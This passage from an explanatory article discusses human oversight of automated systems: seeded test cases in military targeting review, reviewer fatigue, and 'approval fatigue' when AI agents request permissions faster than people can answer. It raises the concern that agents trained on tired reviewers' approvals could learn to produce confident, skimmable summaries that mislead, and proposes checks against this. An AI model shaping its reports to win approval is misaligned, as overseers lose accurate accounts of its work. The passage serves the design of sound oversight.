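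In targeting, a missed seed could also get someone killed if it reached the officers who plan strikes. Closed cases, in which the unit has since learned the truth, are safer seeds than invented nominations about living people, but the software must still stop them from leaving the review screen, and someone should test that block before the first seed is used. Running the seeds in a separate training session would remove the danger, but analysts would know it was a test and might behave like the doctors who knew about the video.

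Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers would then have less reason to hide their mistakes than if they were penalized. These responses also suit errors caused by fatigue better than penalties do, though they would do little for a reviewer who is under orders to hurry.

### When AI agents ask faster than people can answer

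AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and many ask a person for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many of these requests that they stop paying attention, a problem known as "approval fatigue". If 50 agents each made 40 requests an hour, a single reviewer would have 1.8 seconds per request. With a 30-second minimum, the reviewer could answer only 120 of the 2,000 requests each hour, and the agents would have to wait for answers to the rest.

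Most of the proposals therefore reduce the number of requests instead of speeding up the reviewer. An organisation can let agents take low-risk actions without asking, and have software check anything that doesn't need human judgement. If only 2% of the requests remained, the reviewer would have 90 seconds for each. Safety would then depend on whether the rules sent the right requests to the reviewer, as with review by exception in targeting.

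Agents can also finish a connected piece of work and present all the changes together. A reviewer who spends five minutes on 20 related file edits averages 15 seconds on each, but can see how they fit together, which might not be clear from 20 separate requests. The log should record the time for the whole batch, because the time per edit no longer means much. Those monitoring the log should also check whether reviewers take longer over larger or more complicated batches. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when review time stays flat as the work becomes more complex, as P's would.

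They argue from earlier research on automation and did not test these measures together. One concern is that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training could make agents produce more of them, and the falling review times would look like an improvement in the agents. They suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire, and comparing its summaries with raw records of what it did.

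Gaube and colleagues accept that watching every action may be impractical when many agents work together. Their framework also includes slower oversight, in which staff study how an AI system behaves over days or weeks and can retrain it or restrict its use. Nobody then reviews most individual actions, so the useful time records would be how often staff examine a sample, how long they spend on it and how quickly they can stop the agents if they find a problem.
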